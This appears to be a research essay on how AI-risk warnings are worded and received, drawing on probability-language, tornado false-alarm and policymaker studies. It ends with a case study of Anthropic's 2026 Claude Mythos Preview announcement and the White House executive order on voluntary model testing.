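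Journalists can explain these labels clearly. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) told readers that Critical meant the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Anthropic's labels seem harder to explain. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds* describes ASLs as grades that Anthropic gives its models, with ASL-2 meaning that a model meets baseline safety. That is wrong under the revised policy, and it could lead readers to think that ASL-3 is a better grade than ASL-2.

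All these labels also hide uncertainty. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. A threshold turns such a judgement into a yes or no, which makes it easier to decide which safeguards to use but makes a model just below the threshold look much safer than one just above it.

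### What readers think "very likely" means

A developer could describe the chance of harm in words instead of levels. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does this, with a fixed meaning for each term. In its 2007 report, "very likely" meant a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

In an experiment published in 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether readers understand the terms. They asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences from the report and estimate the probabilities that the IPCC meant. The volunteers' typical estimate for "very likely" was closer to 70% than to 90%, and their estimates for "very unlikely" were well above 10%. Misreadings persisted even when volunteers had access to the IPCC's table of definitions.

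The researchers then printed the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". This brought people's estimates closer to the intended ranges. In a national American survey published in 2012, printed ranges helped regardless of people's political and environmental views. A study published in 2014 found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. Even with the numbers, readers' estimates were still too close to 50%.

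Part of this error may come from the scale, because someone who is unsure what "very likely" means can guess far below 95% but only slightly above it. Careless answers therefore pull the average towards the middle. This would make little difference to a government reading the average, but the typical careful reader may understand the terms better than the averages suggest.

For rare disasters, errors towards the middle exaggerate the danger. If a developer calls a catastrophe "very unlikely", meaning 0.5%, and readers take that to mean 20%, they think it is forty times as likely as the developer does. In the earlier licensing example, they would support a rule that was not worth its cost. Readers who hear that safeguards will "very likely" work may also be too pessimistic. If the developer means 95% and readers assume 70%, they think failure is six times as likely as the developer does. But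 a warning that a serious attack is "very likely" would sound weaker than the developer intended.

Even a reader who knows the IPCC's definition of "very unlikely" cannot tell from the term whether that licensing rule is worthwhile, because the term covers everything from almost zero to 10% and the rule breaks even at 1%.

Developers seldom offer even that much precision. OpenAI associates High capability in biology with a "significantly increased likelihood" of terrorist attacks, without giving a number. The lesson from climate reports applies well to AI in one respect, because people read the same English words in both cases. But climate scientists can derive probabilities from long records and physical models, while a developer might have to guess. If so, the printed range should be wide enough to show that uncertainty.

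### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

If developers warn about one model after another and no disaster follows, people might stop listening. Some already cite OpenAI's partial withholding of GPT-2 in 2019 as a false alarm. Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence on whether false alarms do harm, because American forecasters issue many of them and then check whether a tornado came. In the early 2010s, about three-quarters were false alarms.

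*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with different rates of false alarms. It estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%. This suggests that people who had experienced many false alarms were less likely to take shelter.

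Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but they will then miss more tornadoes. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons says forecasters have raised their threshold for warnings and sees merit in this despite the risk.

Warning of more tornadoes may not protect more people if the extra false alarms make them less likely to respond. Suppose one office warns of 60 out of 100 tornadoes, with few false alarms, and 80% of people respond. An office with a lower threshold warns of 80, but issues so many false alarms that only 60% respond. In both places, people take shelter in 48% of cases. If false alarms didn't affect behaviour, the second office's figure would be 64%. So it is important to know whether the cry-wolf effect is real.

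Surveys have produced conflicting evidence on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, studied residents of the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm rate predicted neither whether people took protective action nor what they thought the rate was. Residents generally believed that warnings were more accurate than they are. An earlier telephone survey also found that people misjudged the local rate, but people in counties with more false alarms took less protective action.

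Lim and colleagues' results raise a problem for Simmons and Sutter. If people do not know how often local warnings are wrong, it is unclear how false alarms could make them stop responding. People may stop responding out of habit, without ever estimating a rate. Storms that are hard to forecast may also be harder to escape, so areas with many false alarms would have more deaths even if false alarms did not change how people respond. Simmons and Sutter allowed for many differences between tornadoes, but they could not assign false alarms at random.

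Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. People who follow the weather closely may both notice false alarms and prepare for tornadoes, so the finding probably does not mean that false alarms encourage caution.

The experiment in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) avoids some of these problems. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost them a little, and leaving the roads untreated cost them much more if the temperature fell below freezing. Participants saw a forecast and advice from a computer, and the researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm.

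An experiment with 354 participants found a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Slightly reducing the false-alarm rate made no significant difference. Participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions when they were told the probability of freezing.

One explanation is that a probability makes a warning harder to discredit. If a forecaster only tells people to salt the roads and the night turns out mild, her advice looks wrong. Adding that there is a 30% chance of freezing tells people in advance that the night will probably be mild. In a later economic game, recommendations without probabilities were also more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. A forecast that combined a probability with a recommendation had most of the benefits of both.

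Stating the odds seems useful for AI warnings. Suppose an institute issues ten independent warnings, each of a 5% chance of disaster. If the institute is right about the odds, there is a 60% chance that none of the disasters happens (0.95^10). If none does, people who heard the warnings without the odds would count ten false alarms, whereas people who heard the odds would know that this was the most likely result.

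The weather research applies less well to AI in other respects. A participant in the salt experiment learned the temperature straight away and could gradually work out how reliable the advice was. AI disasters may take years to happen, or safeguards may prevent them, so the public cannot fairly judge how accurate the warnings were. Many AI announcements also describe what a model can do rather than predict what will happen. If a developer says a model can write exploits and nobody uses it for an attack, the statement was still true, but people may well remember it as a false alarm.

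This also conflicts with the evidence on probability neglect. People used the odds sensibly when deciding about salt, a dull subject, but hardly responded to them when imagining an electric shock. So a stated probability might protect a developer's credibility over several warnings but do little to calm people who have just read about an engineered pandemic.

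## Studies of how policymakers respond to information about AI

Officials who write AI laws work with staff, party leaders and lobbyists, and they may have months to study a warning that a participant in an online experiment reads in minutes. But the wording of a choice can sway officials about as much as it sways other people. Much less is known about how they respond to a warning about a dangerous AI model, because most studies of policymakers and AI measure their attention or general opinions.

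### Do officials react as the public does?

In a meta-analysis published in 2022, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments in which researchers gave the same treatment, such as a particular wording or piece of information, to ordinary people and to political elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. He compared the two groups' responses 162 times. After he corrected for the number of tests, the responses differed significantly in only 19 comparisons (12%). This suggests that experiments on the public are a reasonable guide to how officials respond.

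That conclusion is less secure than it looks. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, left out 23 comparisons that they thought did not belong, such as placebo treatments, and pooled similar ones. The share of significant differences rose to 23%. They also found that only 28 treatments had a significant effect on the public and 30 on the elites. When a treatment affects neither group, the groups look alike even if they would react differently to one that worked. Of the 30 treatments that affected the elites, 63% had a significantly different effect on the public.

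The 63% probably overstates the gap. Elite samples are often small, so luck strongly affects the results. Selecting the experiments with significant elite effects will include some in which luck exaggerated the effect, and the public's results won't share that luck.

Wording can strongly affect even officials whose job is to weigh evidence. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, ran experiments on 2,878 staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. Staff read about a disease that would infect 12,000 people and recommended one of two treatments. One group read that the first treatment would save 4,000 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 12,000 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group read about the same treatments, described by deaths instead of lives saved. With the first,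 8,000 people would die, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 12,000 would. The second treatment was recommended by 22% of the group that read about lives saved and 65% of the group that read about deaths.

The two versions differ slightly in content, because the one about saving people never states that everyone else will die. Banuri and colleagues think this omission should have made the gamble more popular in that version, so it probably doesn't explain the result. In a small follow-up with 81 of the British department's economists, discussing the problem in pairs did not reduce the effect of the wording.

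Banuri and colleagues also gave staff a table of results to interpret. When the table was about a skin cream, 65% read it correctly. When the same numbers were about raising the minimum wage, 45% did, and people were more likely to get it wrong if the right answer went against their views on inequality. Officials could misread an AI evaluation in the same way. Suppose 30 out of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help, and 12 out of 30 complete it with only a search engine. The success rates are 30% and 40%, so the test found no uplift. But an official who already expects the model to be dangerous may compare only the 30 successes with the 12 and conclude that the model helped.

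### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

One large experiment tested what gets politicians to look at information about AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, two political scientists at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators. Each office received one of six messages at random, which combined three kinds of content with two themes, technological competition and ethics:

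- A narrative email told a story, for example about competition between the United States and China, or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.
- An expert-information email gave neutral facts about AI and a fact sheet.
- A control email described the think tank and linked to its website.

Every email also invited the legislator to a webinar that December. Schiff and Schiff recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it. Their paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, reports that engagement was 34% higher with a narrative than with the control email, and 28% higher with expert information. The difference between narratives and expert information was too small to show that either worked better. Emails about ethics attracted as much interest as emails about competition, regardless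 of party.

These are relative increases. If 100 out of 1,000 offices had responded to the control email (an invented figure), about 134 would have responded to a narrative and 128 to expert information. The control email contained little about AI, so part of the increase may only mean that legislators would rather read about AI than about a think tank. Comparing the narrative with the expert information is more informative, since both emails had substantive content. A vivid story can apparently get an office's attention as well as a fact sheet can, even on a technical subject.

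The experiment measured engagement, not beliefs or votes. An office might click on a story because it was alarming or interesting, or because a staff member needed material for a briefing. A legislator could attend the whole webinar and come away opposed to regulation. The experiment also took place about a year before ChatGPT's release, when few legislators had heard much about AI. Legislators in states without AI laws were more likely to respond, which suggests that novelty was part of the appeal. Responses to a 2021 email about facial recognition are therefore weak evidence of how legislators would treat a 2026 warning about a model that builds exploits.

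More recent evidence on warnings comes mainly from people trying to persuade politicians. In September 2024, ControlAI, a British campaign group, began briefing parliamentarians on the risk that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* covers 140 first meetings, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with only their staff. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed the group's statement. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that two House of Lords debates followed, and that in March MPs from several parties proposed an amendment, drafted with the group's help, to a cybersecurity bill.

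Signing a public statement is a bigger commitment for a politician than clicking on a link. Extinction was also the least persuasive theme in the public message tests, so politicians who sit through a meeting may respond differently from people choosing between short messages. But there was no comparison group, so these figures don't show how many signatures the same team would have collected by talking about fraud or jobs. Parliamentarians who agree to meet a campaign group may also already be worried.

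### What officials think about AI

Local US officials became more worried about AI around the time ChatGPT brought it to wide public attention. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans, support rose from 43% to 68%. The two surveys used separate samples and many things happened between them, so the change isn't evidence for the effect of any one announcement.

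Expectations of harm and support for regulation rose together, but the two were only weakly linked in individual officials. After Hatz and colleagues controlled for party, age and other traits, an official who was one point more in favour of regulation on a five-point scale expected only about 0.05 points more harm, a difference that was not statistically significant. The true link may be stronger, because the researchers counted "don't know" answers as neutral. Still, Democrats and Republicans expected fairly similar effects from AI and disagreed more about what to do. As in the 2013 hazard study, thinking something is dangerous and wanting strict rules for it are partly separate opinions.

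More than half of these officials did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, which might make them easy to sway. In the survey's only experiment, Hatz and colleagues asked some officials, chosen at random, to think about local children who might still be alive in 2100. Those officials' views of AI's long-term effects differed from the others' by 0.12 points on a five-point scale, which could easily be chance. The prompt was about the distant future and mentioned no danger, so the result is weak evidence of how officials would react to an alarming prompt.

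State legislators also agreed more about AI's risks than about the remedies. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, invited 7,355 of them to take a survey in late 2021. Only 129 offices answered, or about 2%, and those were probably more interested in AI than the rest. Among respondents, 73% considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, including 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. But 67% of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Almost everyone (96%) supported the general idea that AI should be managed carefully, but just 45% would support a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products.

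These surveys are now several years old. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by state AI committees, states that what policymakers consider when they legislate on AI is still largely unknown.

### Does Congress follow public discussion?

A warning that doesn't persuade officials directly might still reach them through their voters. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for this effect in about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag "#AI" and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. Members of Congress posted 6.7 tweets about AI in an average week, and about 1.5 more (22%) when public tweeting was one standard deviation higher. A similar rise in congressional tweeting came with only a 2% increase in public tweeting.

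Public tweets about innovation were associated with a 20% increase in congressional tweets on the same subject, but the results for ethics (13%) and competition with other countries (4%) were not statistically significant. Schiff concludes that Congress may listen to the public mainly when people discuss AI's economic side. These results support that conclusion only weakly. Members of Congress posted just 413 tweets about AI ethics in three years, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of 13%.

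A product launch or a scandal could also make the public and members of Congress tweet about AI in the same week. Schiff tried to address this by testing whether public tweets predicted congressional ones in later weeks, and found that they did. But politicians can react to the same news a week or two later without being influenced by the public. People who use the hashtag "#AI" also aren't typical voters. Schiff tracked three subjects, and catastrophic risk was not among them, so the study can't show whether Congress would follow public alarm about it.

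Politicians can also take up a subject without much public pressure. Over the three years, ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half, while its share of the public's AI tweets rose only from 5–6% to 8%. *Looking through a policy window* finds that although advocates of AI ethics were remarkably successful at getting people in policy circles to discuss it, they only partly succeeded in changing a federal agenda built around economic growth and competition with other countries.

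### How AI bills become partisan

Jacobson and colleagues also studied how four state AI laws passed. One was a 2019 Idaho law regulating software that courts use to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters of the bill warned about racial bias, and opponents called the problem theoretical. The Republican sponsor then stressed instead that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. The bill passed unanimously, but only after its supporters had dropped the requirement to show that the software was free from bias. The new framing, the weaker rule, or both may have won votes.

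Two cases in Colorado also suggest that testimony from academics can influence legislators. In 2021, a bill on insurers' use of AI passed on a party-line vote, with civil rights and consumer groups in favor and insurance companies opposed. A bill on facial recognition the next year won some Republican support, even from vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Six academics testified for the second bill and none for the first. Legislators of both parties had said in the survey that they would listen to academics on AI's ethical and security implications, so the testimony may have helped. But the bills affected different industries, and the insurance industry sent far more opponents than the makers of facial recognition did.

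Jacobson and colleagues conclude that legislators cooperate more easily when a problem seems new and the rule is mild. If so, both parties could be sympathetic to a warning about a dangerous capability at first, but one could withdraw its support when somebody proposes a new agency to deal with the capability. The warning would then have changed legislators' views without leading to a law.

### Staff, lobbyists and the few who decide

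Some state legislatures meet for only about a month a year, while others have many full-time staff. In the email experiment, the better-resourced legislatures engaged much more with the think tank's emails, so those with the least access to expertise were also the least likely to read them. The same description of an AI danger could therefore lead to months of hearings in one state and go unread in another.

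Even in Congress, a few members with technical training do much of the work on AI. One of them is Jay Obernolte, a Republican and former game developer who co-led a bipartisan group on AI regulation. "We rely on silos of expertise," he said in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom*. The average effect of a message on legislators is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the law. A warning could raise support for a rule from 45 to 60 members of a 100-seat chamber, and the rule still wouldn't pass if the committee chair refused to schedule a vote. If 55 members already support the rule and the warning persuades only the chair, the rule may pass. Executive decisions can depend on even fewer people, and none of these AI studies tested the officials behind the White House decisions of May and June 2026.

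Lobbyists often get involved before most legislators have a bill to vote on. Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico that software lobbyists were helping to shape California's main AI bill, and were talking to legislators in New York, Massachusetts and Illinois before those states had introduced theirs. By the time a warning becomes public, lobbyists and sponsors may already have decided which responses are on offer. The choice of options can matter a great deal, as the polls on banning advanced AI showed.

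Political spending can also stop a legislator from acting on a warning she believes. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) reports that political groups favouring lighter regulation were spending record sums against state candidates who wanted tougher rules. Democratic legislators were sharing bill text and notes on lobbyists in a private chat called "Frontier AI Legislators". Members of such a group may learn about a new danger from colleagues who have already decided how to respond.

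Party also affects whom legislators listen to. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary of research from New York University, says that state legislators respond to their constituents and to national politicians, but most strongly to politically active partisans in their own states. If those partisans take up a warning about AI, legislators may hear more alarm than most of their voters feel.

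Politicians can misjudge public opinion even on subjects they follow closely. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public, and found that the elites overestimated how isolationist Americans were. Nobody has shown that officials make a similar mistake about AI, but they easily could. An official who saw a poll about fears that AI threatens human survival might expect voters to punish inaction, even if few voters had ranked AI among their top issues.

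## The Claude Mythos Preview announcement and the government response in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Over the next eight weeks, a senior White House adviser compared testing such models to drug approval, the administration drafted a much milder order, and President Trump cancelled it hours before the signing ceremony and then signed nearly the same text. The model and Anthropic's description of it hardly changed in that time, so they can't explain why the policy kept changing.

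### What Anthropic announced

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview showed that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe" if such abilities spread to people who would not use them safely.

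Anthropic therefore gave the model only to organisations that could use it to repair software. Eleven joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. In October it replaced this arrangement with a programme that lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

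The name "Mythos" comes from the Greek for "narrative" and does not indicate danger, as OpenAI's label "Critical" does. Any alarm probably came from the abilities Anthropic described and its decision to restrict access.

Anthropic published three documents that day, and they differ in tone. The technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), called the model "a watershed moment for security". The *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) concluded that overall "catastrophic risks remain low". That conclusion covers chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' wishes, and AI that automates research, but not hacking, so the two statements are consistent. Someone who read only that "catastrophic risks remain low" would not have known why Anthropic was withholding the model.

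According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's scaling policy did not require the restriction. Mythos Preview had not crossed any capability threshold that would have required it, so the company relied on its own judgement of the hacking results.

### How much outsiders could check

The most striking of those results came from a test on the Firefox web browser, in which Mythos Preview turned known flaws into working exploits 181 times. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. But the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines an attack, and almost every success used the same two flaws. Carlini and colleagues also described an exploit that escaped a browser's sandbox, but withheld the details to give the browser's makers time to fix the flaws.

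The announcement stressed how old some of the flaws were. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, but Carlini and colleagues wrote in the technical account that it was not critical and would be hard to exploit. A flaw's age shows that earlier searches missed it but doesn't indicate how much harm it could do.

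More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They posted hashes, or digital fingerprints, of documents covering several unpublished flaws and exploits. Once Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can check it against its hash to confirm that it existed in April. The researchers pointed out that until then, the documents could be empty.

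The claim about thousands of serious flaws also relied on extrapolation. Professional testers had checked 198 of the model's reports and given 89% of them exactly the same severity rating as the model. However, Anthropic sends these testers the flaws that look most serious, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest.

Officials and journalists therefore had to take much of the announcement on trust. Some independent experts did so. The software developer Willison (2026) endorsed the restriction the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

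Britain could check the model's capabilities itself through the AI Security Institute, a government body that has tracked AI's hacking skills since 2023. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports its tests, including some in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

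The institute had also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the results are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

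Most real networks would be harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no active defenders and where the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended organisations once it had access to their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. It advised organisations to install updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep logs, which they should already have been doing.

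### Was the model overhyped?

Sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated. They said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its launch caused no catastrophe. Others pointed out that older and smaller models could already spot serious flaws. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published by the research group Epoch AI on 11 June 2026, checked these arguments against the public evidence.

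Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, into an index and compared Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain, but Epoch considers Mythos Preview much better at building exploits.

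The sceptics reasonably thought that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, whereas Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger version in April. Both models also scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which were too easy to show a difference between them. The AI Security Institute first reported that Mythos Preview could not finish a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but the April version later completed it in three of ten attempts.

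Epoch AI found much weaker evidence of an advance in finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws in public records was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations were also searching much harder, with help from Anthropic's credits. The May number was about 3.6 times the baseline, and searching 3.6 times as much with an older model would have produced the same increase if the organisations had kept finding flaws at the same rate.

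The program curl, which transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices, provided a harder test because its maintainers had already used several other AI tools to look for flaws. In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned the code on the maintainers' behalf. The report listed five vulnerabilities, but the maintainers accepted only one, of low severity. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that the model was much better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Epoch similarly concluded that other AI systems had apparently already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could.

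Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced an October curl release that would fix 22 flaws, including one of high severity, a rating the project had used only twice since 2021. Unless programmers introduced all 22 after May, the scan missed some of them. This fits Stenberg's doubts about the model, but repeated scans might have found more than this single one did.

Anthropic later began offering open-source projects free scans. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg writes that the service reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl in November. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. They had recently raised their standards, and Stenberg did not know which model Anthropic had used. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with any developer's count of the vulnerabilities its model has found, because the software's maintainers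 may confirm far fewer.

Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* on 22 May that they had been most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine these exploits into complete attacks. In April, Carlini and colleagues had already written that Opus 4.6, which was generally available, found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. The thousands of flaws that Anthropic put near the top of its announcement are therefore weaker evidence of a leap than the exploits. The sceptics were partly right about the model's ability to find flaws, but the evidence is against them on its ability to exploit flaws.

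### From the bank meeting to the signed order

American officials acted before the public had time to react. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of major banks on 7 April, the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). They wanted to be sure the banks knew about the risk and were protecting their systems. Many of the executives were already in Washington for another event. Anthropic had been discussing the model with officials before announcing it.

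Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. In another interview, he made the government sound in charge of the release, saying Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out". In its announcement, Anthropic had mentioned no such agreement and had presented the restriction as its own decision, which made the company sound responsible.

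By early May, officials were considering an executive order. On 6 May, Hassett said that future models that might create vulnerabilities should be released to the public only after they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a drug off the American market. Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the order would make testing mandatory. On 5 May, the Commerce Department had announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would voluntarily let the government test their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did.

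The draft order was much milder than Hassett's comparison suggested. It let developers choose whether to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May, with the heads of AI companies present. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

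David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning and reportedly passed on fears that a voluntary system could turn into licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) cites press reports that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, whose companies both develop AI, also spoke to Trump before the cancellation. Trump told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker".

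Görgen notes that the order's text did not support Hassett's comparison to drug approval. The comparison may have made the order easier to attack, since people who heard it would expect the government to be able to stop a model's release. It probably wasn't decisive, because Sacks had read a draft that ruled out licensing and still worried that the reviews would become mandatory.

On 2 June, Trump signed the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers. The order also directs agencies to strengthen their own systems and creates a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

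| | Hassett's comparison, 6 May | Draft order, 21 May | Signed order, 2 June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must developers take part? | Unclear | No | No |
| How long can the government have access before other outsiders do? | Not stated | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Can the government block a release? | Implied by "proven safe" | No | No |

News reports and legal analyses gave different impressions of how much the executive order had changed before it was signed. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* says the signed version is narrower and the cancelled one had stricter requirements. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), published by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies only two notable differences, the shorter period of access and a role for the Commerce Secretary. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order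 on AI*, calls the text nearly identical to the leaked draft.

Central banks elsewhere also responded in ways that required no new law. The Bank of Canada met the country's major lenders on 10 April, and the Bank of England planned to ask bank and insurance executives about their preparations, Bloomberg reported.

The European Union, by contrast, had already passed its AI Act in 2024. The act's rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them in August 2026. Legislators had set both dates long before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

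### How much the presentation mattered

The American response does not show that alarming language prompts governments to act, because the model's abilities had changed too. Officials might have called the same meeting and drafted the same order if Anthropic had described Mythos Preview in dry terms. Isolating the effect of the description would require comparing the responses to two equally capable models that their developers described differently.

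GPT-5.5 is the closest comparison, but not a very good one. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* explains that OpenAI also gave a cybersecurity version to selected companies and agencies. But GPT-5.5 was less capable than the April version of Mythos Preview, and it came out when officials were already responding to Anthropic's model. If GPT-5.5 caused less alarm, either difference could be the reason.

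The restriction also reduced the immediate danger, since criminals could not simply buy access, and this makes the government's response even harder to interpret. An official who saw no need for a strict rule may have doubted Anthropic's claims, or believed them and thought the company had already dealt with the problem.

The timing rules out some explanations. Public alarm about the announcement can't have caused a bank meeting on the same day. Anthropic's wording also can't explain why the White House went from talking about proof of safety on 6 May to cancelling a voluntary scheme on 21 May. By then, the people around Trump were arguing more about how to describe the rule than about how to describe the model. Hassett compared the rule to drug approval, while one source called it "just something doomers wanted", using "doomers" as a mocking term for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

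The case fits Slovic's idea of signal value. Officials were responding to what Mythos Preview suggested about later models, not to an attack carried out with it. Hassett called it "the first of them" when he explained why the government needed a permanent testing system.

### Too much, too little or about right?

Epoch's review came out nine days after Trump signed the order, so a fair judgement of the order has to exclude it. Officials had Anthropic's technical account, and by early June they could also consider the curl result and other outside evidence. None of this evidence showed how likely it was that someone would use such a model to cause a disaster.

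The charge of overreaction is weak against the signed order. Even an official who dismissed everything Anthropic had claimed had good reason to strengthen government systems, because the sceptics said that ordinary AI tools were finding serious flaws. The reviews are also voluntary, so a developer that objects to the delay can decline. The charge would be stronger against the mandatory approval that Hassett seemed to describe, because it could delay useful models for months and the evidence did not show that the danger justified this.

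The shorter review period may have made the scheme more workable, though it gives testers less time with each model. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent period in which companies released six models in three months, and they question whether the government has enough staff to review so many. At that pace, 90-day reviews would mean examining about six models at once, while 30-day reviews would mean about two.

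CSIS, a Washington think tank, judges that the order did too little. It expects few practical changes because the main developers had already agreed to voluntary testing. That seems right, but the order was an underreaction only if a better policy was available. Mandatory testing would have added little as long as all the main developers took part voluntarily. It would have mattered if one of them refused or a new competitor stayed out, and nobody could say in June how likely that was.

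After the cancellation but before the signing, Frazier and Rozenshtein raised a different risk of doing little. If a serious AI cyberattack came when the government had no settled process, they argued, officials under pressure would improvise an indiscriminate response. This is the pattern of neglect and overcorrection that Jones and Baumgartner describe. The signed order reduces that risk by giving agencies some practice, but it leaves them no authority over a developer that won't cooperate.

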